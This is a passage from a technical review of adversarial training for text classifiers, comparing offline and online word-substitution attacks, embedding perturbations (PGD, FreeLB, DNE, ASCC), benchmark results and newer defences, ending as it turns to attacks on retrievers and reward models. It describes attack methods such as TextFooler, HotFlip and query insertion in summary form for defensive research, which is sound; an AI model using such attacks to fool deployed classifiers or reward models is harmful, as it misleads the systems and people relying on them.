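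The table gives robust accuracy, which counts a text as safe only if both TextFooler and best-first search fail. Training times are multiples of ordinary training time.

| Texts added to training | IMDB | IMDB training time | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 1 | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| One random version | 50.3% | 1.5 | 83.5% | 52.2% |
| Eight random versions | 60.9% | 8 | 83.3% | 61.3% |
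| TextFooler, offline | 49.0% | 56 | 83.5% | 61.5% |
| Best-first, offline | 54.3% | 60 | 84.6% | 62.3% |
| Worst of 1,000 random, online | 68.5% | 249 | 84.9% | 66.0% |
| TextFooler, online | 67.4% | 58 | 84.0% | 65.3% |
| Best-first, online | 78.9% | 271 | 85.3% | 68.7% |

On IMDB, augmenting with eight random versions of each example beat both offline attacks with about a seventh of the computation, and on the other two datasets random augmentation roughly matched them. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of attacking a model once and retraining "seems misguided". Attacking with best-first search throughout training gave the best result on all three datasets, and on IMDB it was 25 points better than the same search used offline. None of these methods noticeably lowered clean accuracy. The differences on SST-2 are small, probably because its short sentences leave little to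 attack.

Random augmentation works through quantity. With one added version per review, random choice gave 50.3%, TextFooler 49.0% and best-first search 54.3%, so a good search produced more useful individual examples. Random versions do better overall because they take little enough compute to add in bulk, though the benefit had levelled off by twelve per review, which gave 60.1%. FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings instead of words, reached 62.5% in only 1.8 times the ordinary training time.

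Most of the IMDB results for the search-based methods come from single runs because training was slow. The random augmentation results varied by one to two points between runs, so the difference between one random version and offline TextFooler means little. The gap between offline and online best-first search is far too large to be explained by variation of that size.

### Adaptation or variety?

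Besides targeting the current model, online training can provide more varied examples. Ivgi and Berant trained for three epochs, so online training could use three different adversarial versions of each review, while offline training used the same one three times. Some of the gain may come from this variety.

The random results give a rough idea of how much of the gain comes from training on more versions of each review. Increasing the number of random versions from one to four raised robust accuracy on IMDB from 50.3% to 57.0%, about seven points. Switching from offline to online attacks raised it by 18 points with TextFooler and 25 with best-first search. Adapting the attacks to the model as it trains therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement, but the experiment lacks a proper control, which would train on three offline adversarial versions per review.

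Online TextFooler took only slightly longer than the offline version on IMDB, which is surprising because online training has to attack each review in every epoch. On BoolQ it took more than three times as long, which is closer to what one would expect.

### An unseen search in a familiar space

Ivgi and Berant also tested the trained models against each search method separately, adding a genetic algorithm that none of the training had used. These are the robust accuracies on IMDB:

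| Training | Random sampling | TextFooler | Best-first | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| Best-first, offline | 75.4% | 76.9% | 58.6% | 64.1% |
| Worst of 1,000 random, online | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| TextFooler, online | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| Best-first, online | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

Online best-first training also did best against the genetic attack, so its benefit isn't limited to the search used in training. But its lead over online random sampling shrank from 10.5 points under the best-first attack to 2.3 under the genetic attack. Much of the larger lead may come from using the same search in training and testing.

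All four attacks use the same dictionary and filters, so the genetic algorithm tests the classifier on an unseen search method but under the same rules. With fewer than four synonyms per replaceable word and thousands of training reviews, a classifier trained under these rules has probably already encountered most of the permitted replacements.

There is also a way for robust accuracy to rise without any real improvement. Raina, Tan and colleagues demonstrated it in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) by changing how a trained classifier turns its raw scores, $l_1, \dots, l_C$, into probabilities:

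$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ pushes the model's confidence in its most probable label towards 100% without changing which label that is. A search for small drops in confidence then finds almost none. On a set of one-sentence film reviews, this alone raised a classifier's accuracy under attack by TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. Some adversarial training procedures produce the same overconfidence by accident, so Raina and colleagues recommend adjusting the temperature before testing.

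Ivgi and Berant don't report such a check. However, their random sampling attack looks only for a wrong answer and doesn't use the model's confidence to guide its search, so at least the gain against it is real. Under this attack, online best-first training raised accuracy on IMDB from 73.1% to 87.0%, while the offline version reached only 75.4%.

### The same comparison on news articles

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) compares adversarial examples made in advance with examples made for each training batch. It uses AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics.

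Generating examples during training required a fast attack. The Geometry Attack uses gradients to find the most influential word and the direction in which to move the text's vector to raise the loss. BERT proposes replacements, and a filter removes those whose word embeddings are too different from the original's. The attack then picks the replacement that moves the text furthest in that direction, and repeats. It takes 0.44 seconds per article, compared with 2.48 for TextFooler, and can process many articles at once.

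| Attack used in the test | Success, no defence | Examples made in advance | Examples made during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry Attack | 86.2% | 55.3% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 87.6% | 59.4% | 25.1% |
| PWWS | 63.6% | 42.0% | 26.1% |
| BAE-R | 17.9% | 16.5% | 10.7% |

Online training did much better against the first three attacks, again without lowering clean accuracy. It also used fresh examples in each of three epochs, so variety may again explain some of the difference. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, while the Geometry Attack takes them from BERT and filters them with embeddings. The PWWS result is therefore evidence that online training can help against a rule not seen in training, although the two sources must share many synonyms.

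### A2T: a cheaper attack

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* made the search for adversarial examples faster with an attack called A2T. A2T resembles TextFooler but ranks all the words with one gradient calculation instead of deleting them one at a time. It also replaces TextFooler's sentence encoder with a smaller one that needs a tenth of the memory. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Changing only the ranking would have cut the time to 8,760 seconds.

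Training begins with one epoch on the original texts. Each of the next three epochs starts with a new round of attacks, which produces adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set and runs the model at most 200 times per text. In preliminary tests, larger shares did not reliably improve robustness.

The researchers then attacked BERT with A2T itself and four other attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after A2T training.

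| Attack and source of words | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (embeddings) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler (embeddings) | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE (BERT) | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS (WordNet) | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
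| PSO (HowNet) | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

BAE, PWWS and PSO take their words from different sources than A2T does, so they follow rules the model did not see in training. On IMDB, A2T training helped against all three and cut PSO's success rate by more than half. On MR and SNLI, it barely helped against any outside attack. TextFooler takes its words from the same kind of embeddings as A2T, but it succeeded on more than 90% of texts in both datasets. One likely reason is that A2T applies much stricter filters and changes at most 10% of the words, so the model never trained on the heavier changes that TextFooler allows. The Geometry Attack could change up to 40% of the words during training, which may be why Meng and colleagues saw more protection against outside attacks.

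The advantage of searching for errors over ordinary augmentation also seems to depend on the training rule, because much of it disappeared when the attack's source of words changed. The researchers trained other BERT models on about the same number of back-translations, or of texts from SSMBA, which hides some words and uses a language model to refill them. Against A2T's own attack on IMDB, A2T training reduced the attack's success rate to 12.7%, while back-translation reduced it to 33.1% and SSMBA to 29.5%. But when the attack took its words from BERT instead of embeddings, the success rate was 61.7% after A2T training and 59.6% after SSMBA. On the other three datasets, the same change reduced A2T's lead over SSMBA from between 8 and 35 percentage points to no more than three.

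The source of replacement words also affected clean accuracy. A2T-MLM, a variant that takes its replacements from BERT, lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four datasets, with the largest drop, 2.4 points, on SNLI. Ordinary A2T raised it slightly on three datasets and lowered it by 0.1 points on SNLI. The researchers think BERT's suggestions change the meaning more often, which fits the human judgements of such attacks described earlier.

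Another of their tests shows why it matters to attack the current model when measuring robustness, not only when training, because stored adversarial examples can make a defence look much stronger than it is. The researchers collected TextFooler texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT and gave them to the A2T-trained model, which classified 94% of those from IMDB correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model directly, it succeeded on 66% of reviews.

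### When adversarial texts ruin clean accuracy

Both A2T and Ivgi and Berant's online training combine adversarial texts with originals. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested training without the originals. They attacked a BERT classifier on SST-2 and trained a new one only on the resulting adversarial texts. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was about 15%. They then restored only the last word the attack had changed in each text, so that the attacked classifier gave the correct answer again. Training on these "friendly" texts gave an accuracy of about 93% on unaltered sentences.

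With two labels, an accuracy of 15% means that the classifier had mostly learned to give the opposite answer. This makes some sense, because every adversarial text contains words that pushed the earlier classifier towards the wrong label, and the new classifier learned to associate those words with the text's original label. The attacked classifier can change its answer without the text's true label changing, so the result doesn't show that the adversarial texts were mislabelled, although some probably were.

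The damage almost disappeared when Zhu and colleagues also trained on the original sentences. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with adversarial texts, 92.7% with friendly texts and 92.4% with neither. Robust accuracy against TextBugger, which edits both characters and words, was 42.0% with adversarial texts, 44.4% with friendly texts and 38.5% with neither. Friendly texts therefore had a small advantage over adversarial texts in ordinary use.

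To save time, Zhu and colleagues made the friendly texts once, before the final training. They acknowledge that the classifier's boundary moves as it learns, so a text that starts only just on the right side may not stay near the boundary. Regenerating the texts during training would address this but would bring back the extra time that online attacks take.

### What newer experiments add

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat Ivgi and Berant's comparison with text edits in a fixed attack space. The closest is in *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), where Li, Zhang and colleagues tested GREATER, a detector of machine-written text. At each training step, they updated an attacker that replaces important words, then trained the detector on its output. They compared GREATER with six augmentation methods under a wide range of attacks. The attacks' average success rate was 45.2% without a defence,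 15.7% with the best augmentation method and 5.5% with GREATER.

The difference was smaller on the six attacks that search for the detector's errors, which succeeded on average 17.5% of the time against the best augmentation method and 12.4% against GREATER. GREATER's own attack still succeeded 46.1% of the time against the detector it had helped to train. Giving the attacker more queries during training made the detector more robust, which supports using a strong search. But the defences also trained on different kinds of changes, and Li and colleagues did not test an offline version of their attack, so it is unclear from these results how much of GREATER's advantage comes from attacking the current model.

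*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) keeps the attack the same, although it changes numerical inputs instead of words. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, trained either on ten adversarial copies of the data made in advance or on new ones made during training. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 29.6% with the copies made in advance and 71.9% with those made during training. Since the first version had ten copies of each example, this suggests that variety alone can't replace attacks that adapt to the model as it trains. Text classifiers may behave differently.

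Newer work is less encouraging about clean accuracy. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that adversarial training made models more resistant to TextFooler and A2T but slightly less accurate on unaltered text.

### Can the search be made cheap enough?

A faster search may also be weaker. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), A2T ran a small neural classifier about 16 times per text and reduced its accuracy from 76.8% to 44.3%. A genetic search ran the classifier about 92 times per text and reduced its accuracy to 5.8%, though it also changed more of the words. A defender who uses A2T saves computation but misses many errors.

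The trade-off looks better for small character edits. *Robustness in Both Domains* introduces a training attack called LEAF, which processes 128 sentences in about two to three seconds, compared with 15 and 118 seconds for two versions of an earlier attack. Training with LEAF gave similar robustness on AG News when the test allowed one character edit per text. The same saving may not be possible for combined synonym swaps, because there are many more possible combinations.

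Attackers also benefit from extra computation. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers of up to about 14 billion parameters and attacked them by appending a short string of tokens. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, but more computation overall. At every model size in the study, the attack success rate rose if attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

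Using a language model as the attacker removes the need for a synonym list, but someone still has to write the model's prompt. *Fight Poison with Poison* compared several prompts for rewriting its detector's training texts. Adding one relevant pair of human-written and machine-written texts to the prompt worked better than a fixed instruction or randomly chosen examples. With four random examples, attacks on the trained detector succeeded about 20% of the time in one setting and nearly 70% in another that differed only in the amount of training data.

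## Does perturbing embeddings do away with hand-written rules?

Most of the defences described so far alter the text, so someone has to decide which words, edits or prompts to allow. A defender can instead alter the embeddings, which are the vectors of numbers that a language model first turns its tokens into. The defender can shift an embedding slightly in any direction, much as an attacker can shift the pixels of an image. The gradient of the loss gives the direction that increases the loss fastest, so finding it takes no thesaurus and no search through combinations of words. Researchers now use the same kind of step on chat models.

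### One step in two dimensions

The usual way to find a harmful shift is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, this part of the procedure climbs, because it looks for a higher loss:

1. Add a small random shift to the text's embeddings.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at that point and move a fixed distance along it.
3. If the total shift is now longer than a chosen radius, shorten it to that radius. This is the projection.
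4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then train the model on the shifted embeddings with the original label.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

where $\delta_t$ is the shift after $t$ steps, $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ is the radius and $\Pi$ is the projection. The attack space is now a ball around the original embeddings instead of a set of texts.

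Suppose a text consists of the single word "touching", whose embedding has just two numbers, (1.00, 2.00). Let the random shift be (−0.02, 0.16), the gradient (0.4, 0.3), the step size 0.4 and the radius 0.4. The gradient has length 0.5, so the step along it is 0.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.32, 0.24), which brings the shift to (0.30, 0.40). The shift's length is now 0.5, which exceeds the radius, so the projection multiplies it by 0.8 to give (0.24, 0.32). The model then trains on the point (1.24, 2.32), which is still labelled positive even though no word in the vocabulary has that embedding. If the gradient stayed the same along the way, moving from the random shift to the final one raised the loss by about 0.15.

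### FreeLB

Each step of PGD needs a full forward and backward pass through the model, so three steps make training several times slower. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the embeddings also gives the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation, but ordinary PGD training uses the parameter gradient only from the last step. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) averages the parameter gradients from all the steps and then updates the model once. The effect is like training on a batch several times larger, which includes each text at several stages of the search for the worst perturbation.

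Zhu and colleagues wanted FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security. It raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They measured robustness only inside the embedding space, by checking how far the loss could rise when the embeddings moved within a small ball. The loss rose less after FreeLB than after ordinary training on all three tasks they tested.

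They also describe an attack on embeddings as strictly stronger than an attack on text, because it can reach points that no text can. This is true only if the ball of allowed perturbations also contains the points that text can reach. Replacing "movie" with "film" swaps one word's embedding for the other's, which may lie well outside a small ball. In Ivgi and Berant's experiment on film reviews, FreeLB took little computation and helped considerably, but attacking with real synonyms throughout training helped much more.

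### Regions drawn around synonyms

Another approach lets the synonyms determine the shape of the region. For example, the region could contain every weighted average of the embeddings of "movie", "film", "picture" and "feature". These averages fill the convex hull of the four points, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. A gradient-based search can move continuously through this region by adjusting the weights, but the region extends only towards words that someone has listed as synonyms.

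Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, introduced one such method, DNE. It draws random weights for each word, adjusts them over several gradient steps to raise the loss, and trains on the points it passes through. To classify a new text, it draws several random averages around each word and combines the model's predictions for them.

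At test time, an attacker may already have replaced "touching" with "moving". DNE then draws its averages from the synonyms of "moving", some of which may not be synonyms of "touching". Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on a larger region that also includes the synonyms of each synonym, at less than half the weight. This was the most important part of the design. Without it, accuracy on IMDB under a genetic attack fell from 75.4% to 30.4%, while leaving out the gradient search reduced it to 40.8%. But synonyms of synonyms can drift away from the original meaning, as from "touching" to "moving" to "shifting", and giving them more weight lowered accuracy on clean text.

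Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, proposed ASCC, which searches the region formed by the listed synonyms alone. A point in the middle of that region corresponds to no word, so ASCC penalises the search for spreading its weight:

$$H(w) = -\sum_j w_j \log w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight on the $j$-th synonym. The penalty is 1.39 when four words have equal weight and about 0.17 when one word has 97% of the weight, so the search tends to end near a real word. With one type of network on IMDB, this penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

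The region's shape mattered a great deal in Dong and colleagues' tests. An LSTM trained with balls around its word embeddings classified 20.1% of IMDB reviews correctly under the genetic attack, even at the best of several radii, compared with 79.0% when trained with ASCC. But ASCC also lowered clean accuracy, from 88.5% to 82.5% for the LSTM and from 92.2% to 77.5% for BERT.

These results came from conditions that favoured the defence, because it used the same synonym list as the attack. In both papers, that list came from the designers of the genetic attack, who had taken each word's eight nearest neighbours among synonym-adjusted embeddings like TextFooler's. The methods search a continuous space, but a written list sets its boundaries.

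### A benchmark that withholds the list

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage in *Searching for an Effective Defender* by giving the attackers and the defenders different synonyms. The attackers used the adjusted embeddings, and the defenders used ordinary GloVe embeddings, which are not corrected for antonyms. They trained BERT with ten published defences and a new one of their own. The attacks could change at most 30% of the words in a news article or 10% of those in an IMDB review, with limits on similarity and on the number of queries.

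The table leaves out three variants of the methods shown. Cells for accuracy under attack list percentages for TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, in that order.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 / 23.5 / 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 / 5.3 / 5.8 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 / 43.3 / 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 / 16.1 / 7.4 |
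| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 / 26.7 / 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 / 18.9 / 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 / 32.9 / 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 / 22.9 / 21.7 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 / 28.2 / 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 / 26.5 / 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 / 37.0 / 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 / 14.1 / 11.0 |
| SAFER (random synonym swaps) | 94.3 | 31.8 / 41.2 / 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 / 40.0 / 38.5 |
| RanMASK (random hidden words) | 91.7 | 37.9 / 45.0 / 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 / 18.0 / 36.0 |
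| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 / 55.9 / 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 / 42.9 / 39.9 |

Adversarial data augmentation beat PGD against all three attacks on AG News, by almost 14 points under TextFooler, but lost to it against all three on IMDB. This report would class the method as offline adversarial training rather than augmentation, because Li and colleagues say that generating its examples requires knowing the specific attack in advance. They don't say how many examples they made, or whether they tested each model against the same attack that generated its training examples. If so, the method had much the same advantage that the benchmark removed for DNE and ASCC.

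Li and colleagues also measured how much the defences benefited from sharing the attacker's synonym list. Under TextFooler on AG News, DNE's accuracy was 44.9% with the attacker's synonyms and 28.7% without them. ASCC's was 39.0% and 28.2%. Ordinary BERT scored 19.1%, so both methods lost more than half of their improvement when the synonym rule changed.

However, this comparison changes more than the novelty of the synonyms. The defenders' lists were probably also worse, because ordinary GloVe neighbours can include antonyms. The lists also overlapped, with about 70% of the words in the defenders' list appearing in the attackers' too. For those words, the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

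### The radius decides the ranking

FreeLB++, which did best in most of the tests, is FreeLB without the projection and with more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Li and colleagues reasoned that the usual radius was too small to prepare a model for real word swaps. They tested this by training PGD and FreeLB at several radii on AG News. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Radius | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
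|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| No limit | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

At a radius of 0.1, PGD beats the 38.6% that adversarial data augmentation achieved under TextFooler. The 14-point gap on AG News therefore reflects the choice of radius at least as much as any difference between working on text and working on embeddings. Clean accuracy hardly changed across the range of radii.

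Even without the radius limit, the number of steps limits the search. Each step has a fixed length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps the shift can be no longer than about $t\alpha$. This is why a radius of 1 gave exactly the same results as no radius. FreeLB++ had its best clean accuracy at 5 steps and its best accuracy under attack at 30, and both declined beyond those points.

FreeLB++'s lead over the other defences should be discounted somewhat, because its settings were tuned for this benchmark, while Li and colleagues took the older methods' settings from the original papers. FreeLB's designers, for example, had chosen theirs for ordinary accuracy. Accuracy figures under attack can also mislead. When SAFER counted votes instead of averaging its predictions, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%, mainly because voting hid small changes in confidence from the attack. For this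 reason, Li and colleagues averaged the predictions in their main comparison.

A later comparison was much less favourable to perturbing embeddings. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained BERT on film reviews and attacked it with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. The attack figures below are average success rates, so lower is better.

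| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 93.5% | 79 min |
| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 93.4% | 211 min |
| A2T | 56.1% | 59.5% | 92.6% | 1,601 min |
| A2T with BERT's words | 57.2% | 49.2% | 92.7% | 1,494 min |
| PGD on embeddings | 60.5% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 158 min |

PGD had the best clean accuracy and almost no effect on average robustness. On IMDB it helped against A2T and BAE, but TextFooler's success rate rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. One possible reason is the small radius of 0.003 that Altinisik and colleagues used. Li and colleagues had found that PGD helped little against TextFooler even at a radius of 0.01, although the two papers may measure length slightly differently.

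Back-translation, a form of plain data augmentation, did best on IMDB and took a small fraction of the time that A2T did. This conflicts with the experiments by A2T's developers, in which A2T training cut the success rate of A2T's own attack on IMDB to 12.7%. In this comparison, the attack still succeeded 51.1% of the time. Such a large difference between two tests of the same method makes it hard to trust any ranking based on a single study.

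### Are these still rules?

Designers of these methods still choose a norm, a radius, a step size and a number of steps, but these choices don't require knowledge of a language. Nobody has to know which words are synonyms in Finnish, or whether "prime" can be replaced with "incipient" in a question about arithmetic. The same few lines of code work for reviews, news and entailment, and a computer can try different radii automatically. This is less work than writing synonym lists, similarity filters and lists of words to leave alone.

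The procedure carries over between tasks better than its settings do. Zhu and colleagues' best radius was 0.15 for two of the GLUE tasks, 0.6 for film reviews and 0.01 for a task about pronouns. Tuning the radius for robustness also requires an attack to test against, and the attack has its own synonym list and filters. The list and filters can influence the defence through the tuning even if no altered text enters the training data.

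Perturbing embeddings also makes it harder to check that the label still holds. People can read "A splendid and affecting picture" and say whether it is still positive, but they can't do that with the point (1.24, 2.32). Zhu and colleagues assume that a small enough shift keeps the meaning. How small it must be depends on the embeddings, and a ball allows shifts of the same size in every direction. A synonym list for "good" can include "great" and exclude "bad", but no radius will do so if the two words lie about equally close to "good".

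A ball of any radius also covers some kinds of change poorly. The shift moves only the embeddings of tokens already in the text, so it cannot represent an inserted sentence, which adds tokens. Reordering keeps the tokens but changes their positions, so to imitate it the shift would have to move many embeddings all the way to those of other words. A ball large enough to allow this would also contain many unrelated texts of the same length. These methods may still help against insertion and reordering by making the model less sensitive in general, but the training does not target either one.

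### Putting the written rules back

Some researchers have responded by combining the two approaches. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MPAT*, argue that small balls imitate natural noise but not the changes a determined attacker makes. Their method first alters the text and then its embeddings:

1. Parse the sentence into phrases and have a paraphrasing model reword them, one phrase per version, so that "This movie make me feel good" becomes "This film make me feel good".
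2. Discard versions that a language model finds less probable than the original.
3. Replace 35% of the words with random synonyms from WordNet.
4. Pick one of the resulting texts at random, shift its embeddings along the gradient in three small steps, and train on it in place of the original.

An extra loss term keeps the model's internal representation of the altered text close to that of the original. Under this report's definitions, the first three steps are data augmentation and the last adds adversarial training.

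Zhang and colleagues then tested each part of their method separately against PWWS. For an LSTM on IMDB, accuracy on the attacked texts was 21.6% without a defence, 23.2% with embedding shifts alone, 44.5% with paraphrases alone and 80.3% with synonyms alone. The complete method reached 83.9%, so almost all of the protection came from the synonym rule. This is unsurprising because PWWS also takes its synonyms from WordNet, and Zhang and colleagues note that training on word replacements has an advantage against attacks that replace words. Embedding shifts helped BERT more than the LSTM, raising its accuracy from 59.4% to 70.4%, compared with 72.1% for synonyms alone.

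One of the networks scored 85.2% on the original IMDB reviews and 88.1% on the attacked ones. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so the reported accuracies are not robust accuracies. The comparison between the parts of the method is more informative than the absolute figures.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Data Augmentation*, tried to keep the shifts close to real words without a list. For each position in the text, a masked language model estimates how well every word in the vocabulary would fit. The method adds random noise to these estimates and replaces the original word's embedding with an average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by the noisy estimates. A loss term penalises the model being trained for changing its prediction. This is data augmentation on embeddings, because the method doesn't search for the model's errors. The method raised accuracy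 under attack from 32.7% to 45.0% on AG News and from 21.0% to 33.9% on MR, but made no difference to BERT on IMDB.

Here the masked language model replaces the thesaurus, and it can again assign high probability to words that fit the context but aren't synonyms. The method reduces this problem by leaving the original word visible when the model predicts alternatives. In the same experiments, FreeLB alone made BERT less robust on three of the four single-text datasets, including AG News and IMDB, where Li and colleagues had found it helpful. Adding the masked-model averages to FreeLB made BERT more robust than FreeLB alone did on all four.

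### Adversarial training on a small budget

Few people now retrain every parameter of a large model for a new task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small part of the model. LoRA, the best-known method, adds small trainable matrices to the existing ones. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) combines this kind of fine-tuning with a single gradient step on the embeddings. The step moves every number in an embedding up or down by the same tiny amount, in the direction that raises the loss.

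Cohen and colleagues trained on a small sample of Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, and tested on clean text and on text with words replaced, deleted or swapped at random. Adversarial training raised LoRA's accuracy by 23.6 points on clean text and by 17 to 19 points on noisy text. When they trained all the parameters, it raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on clean text and by less than one point on noisy text. They suggest that the full model is more prone to overfit the adversarial examples. But LoRA gained more on clean text than on noisy text, so adversarial training may mainly have helped it learn the task from very few examples. The noise was also random, which is a much easier test than an attack.

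A missing letter can split one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, which moves the embeddings far outside any small ball around the originals. On BLESS, a task about how pairs of words are related, the study's embedding step barely changed accuracy on words with a deleted letter (60.8%, against 60.7% for ordinary LoRA). Cohen and colleagues then added a hand-written rule about typos, listing every version of a text with one character changed and using the gradient to choose the most harmful. This rule raised accuracy to 65.1% for deleted letters and from 56.8% to 62.8% for swapped letters, with almost no loss on clean text.

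Cohen and colleagues also found the embedding step less effective for generating answers, and replaced it with texts that GPT-5.2 had written in advance. They prompted it for paraphrases, typos and changes of style that keep the meaning, then trained on whichever version had the highest loss. On TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 200 examples had an F1 score of 68.1 with ordinary LoRA, 76.6 with FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings, and 80.8 with the GPT-5.2 texts. With letters deleted from the input, the scores were 51.6, 60.6 and 65.6. FreeLB did worse than ordinary training on SQuAD, another question-answering task. They also report that the best radius still varies between datasets.

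### A defence that needs no attack

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) goes further and perturbs nothing during training. Its method, PuRe, changes how the model represents every text. In the final layer, the token vectors of a text tend to share one dominant direction, and PuRe removes it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

Each row of $X$ is one token's vector, and $v_1$ is the dominant direction, or first principal component. If $v_1$ were (1, 0), removing this direction would move a token from (5, 0.4) to (0, 0.4). PuRe then combines the resulting vectors into one for the whole text, and the model is fine-tuned as usual. Preventing any single direction from dominating is meant to leave an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit.

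On SST-2, PuRe raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4%, while PGD reached 12.6%, DNE 10.9% and FreeLB 10.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. PuRe also did better than training on up to four stored adversarial examples per text, and the benefit of adding more examples levelled off at about four. However, DNE was more robust to TextFooler on MRPC, and PGD was slightly better against PWWS on SICK.

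PuRe does not specify which texts mean the same and has no radius to tune. However, all three attacks in the main tests edit words or characters and are guided by the model's confidence, so they would be worth repeating after the temperature adjustment that Raina and colleagues recommend.

Someone must also choose how many directions to remove, and the best number depends on the model. For BERT, removing more than one markedly reduced clean accuracy. For Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text, removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1% and did not help against TextBugger or PWWS. Removing three raised accuracy to 13.2% under TextFooler and by about five points under each of the other two attacks. Removing five brought almost no further gain and lowered clean accuracy by another 3.5 points.

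## Which defence holds against changes it was not trained on?

Most of the tests described so far stayed close to the training data, reusing SCPN's templates or Ivgi and Berant's synonyms. A few studies trained models on one kind of change and attacked them with another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* comes closest to a direct comparison of the defences, because the researchers trained the same models in five ways and attacked each version with up to five kinds of change.

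Retrievers, rerankers and reward models give a text a score instead of a label. A retriever turns a search query and every passage in a collection into vectors and scores each passage by its cosine similarity to the query. A reranker then processes the query together with each of the highest-scoring passages to improve their order. A reward model scores a chat model's response to a prompt, and developers use these scores to train chat models.

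The attacks were:

- Noise, which inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or duplicates, deletes or swaps words.
- HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacement tokens.
- Masked-model swaps, which take replacement words from a masked language model.
- Sentence insertion, which puts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all.
- Query insertion, which puts the search query itself into an irrelevant passage. This one doesn't apply to reward models.

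The noise, HotFlip and masked-model swap attacks start from a bad text. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds if an irrelevant passage is ranked first, and an attack on a reward model succeeds if a response that people rejected outscores the one they chose. Starting from a bad text mostly avoids the problem of edits changing the correct label, since a passage about trees still doesn't answer the question "is caffeine an narcotic" after an attacker garbles it.

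### Five training losses

Leaving out a scaling factor, ordinary training of a retriever or reranker minimises

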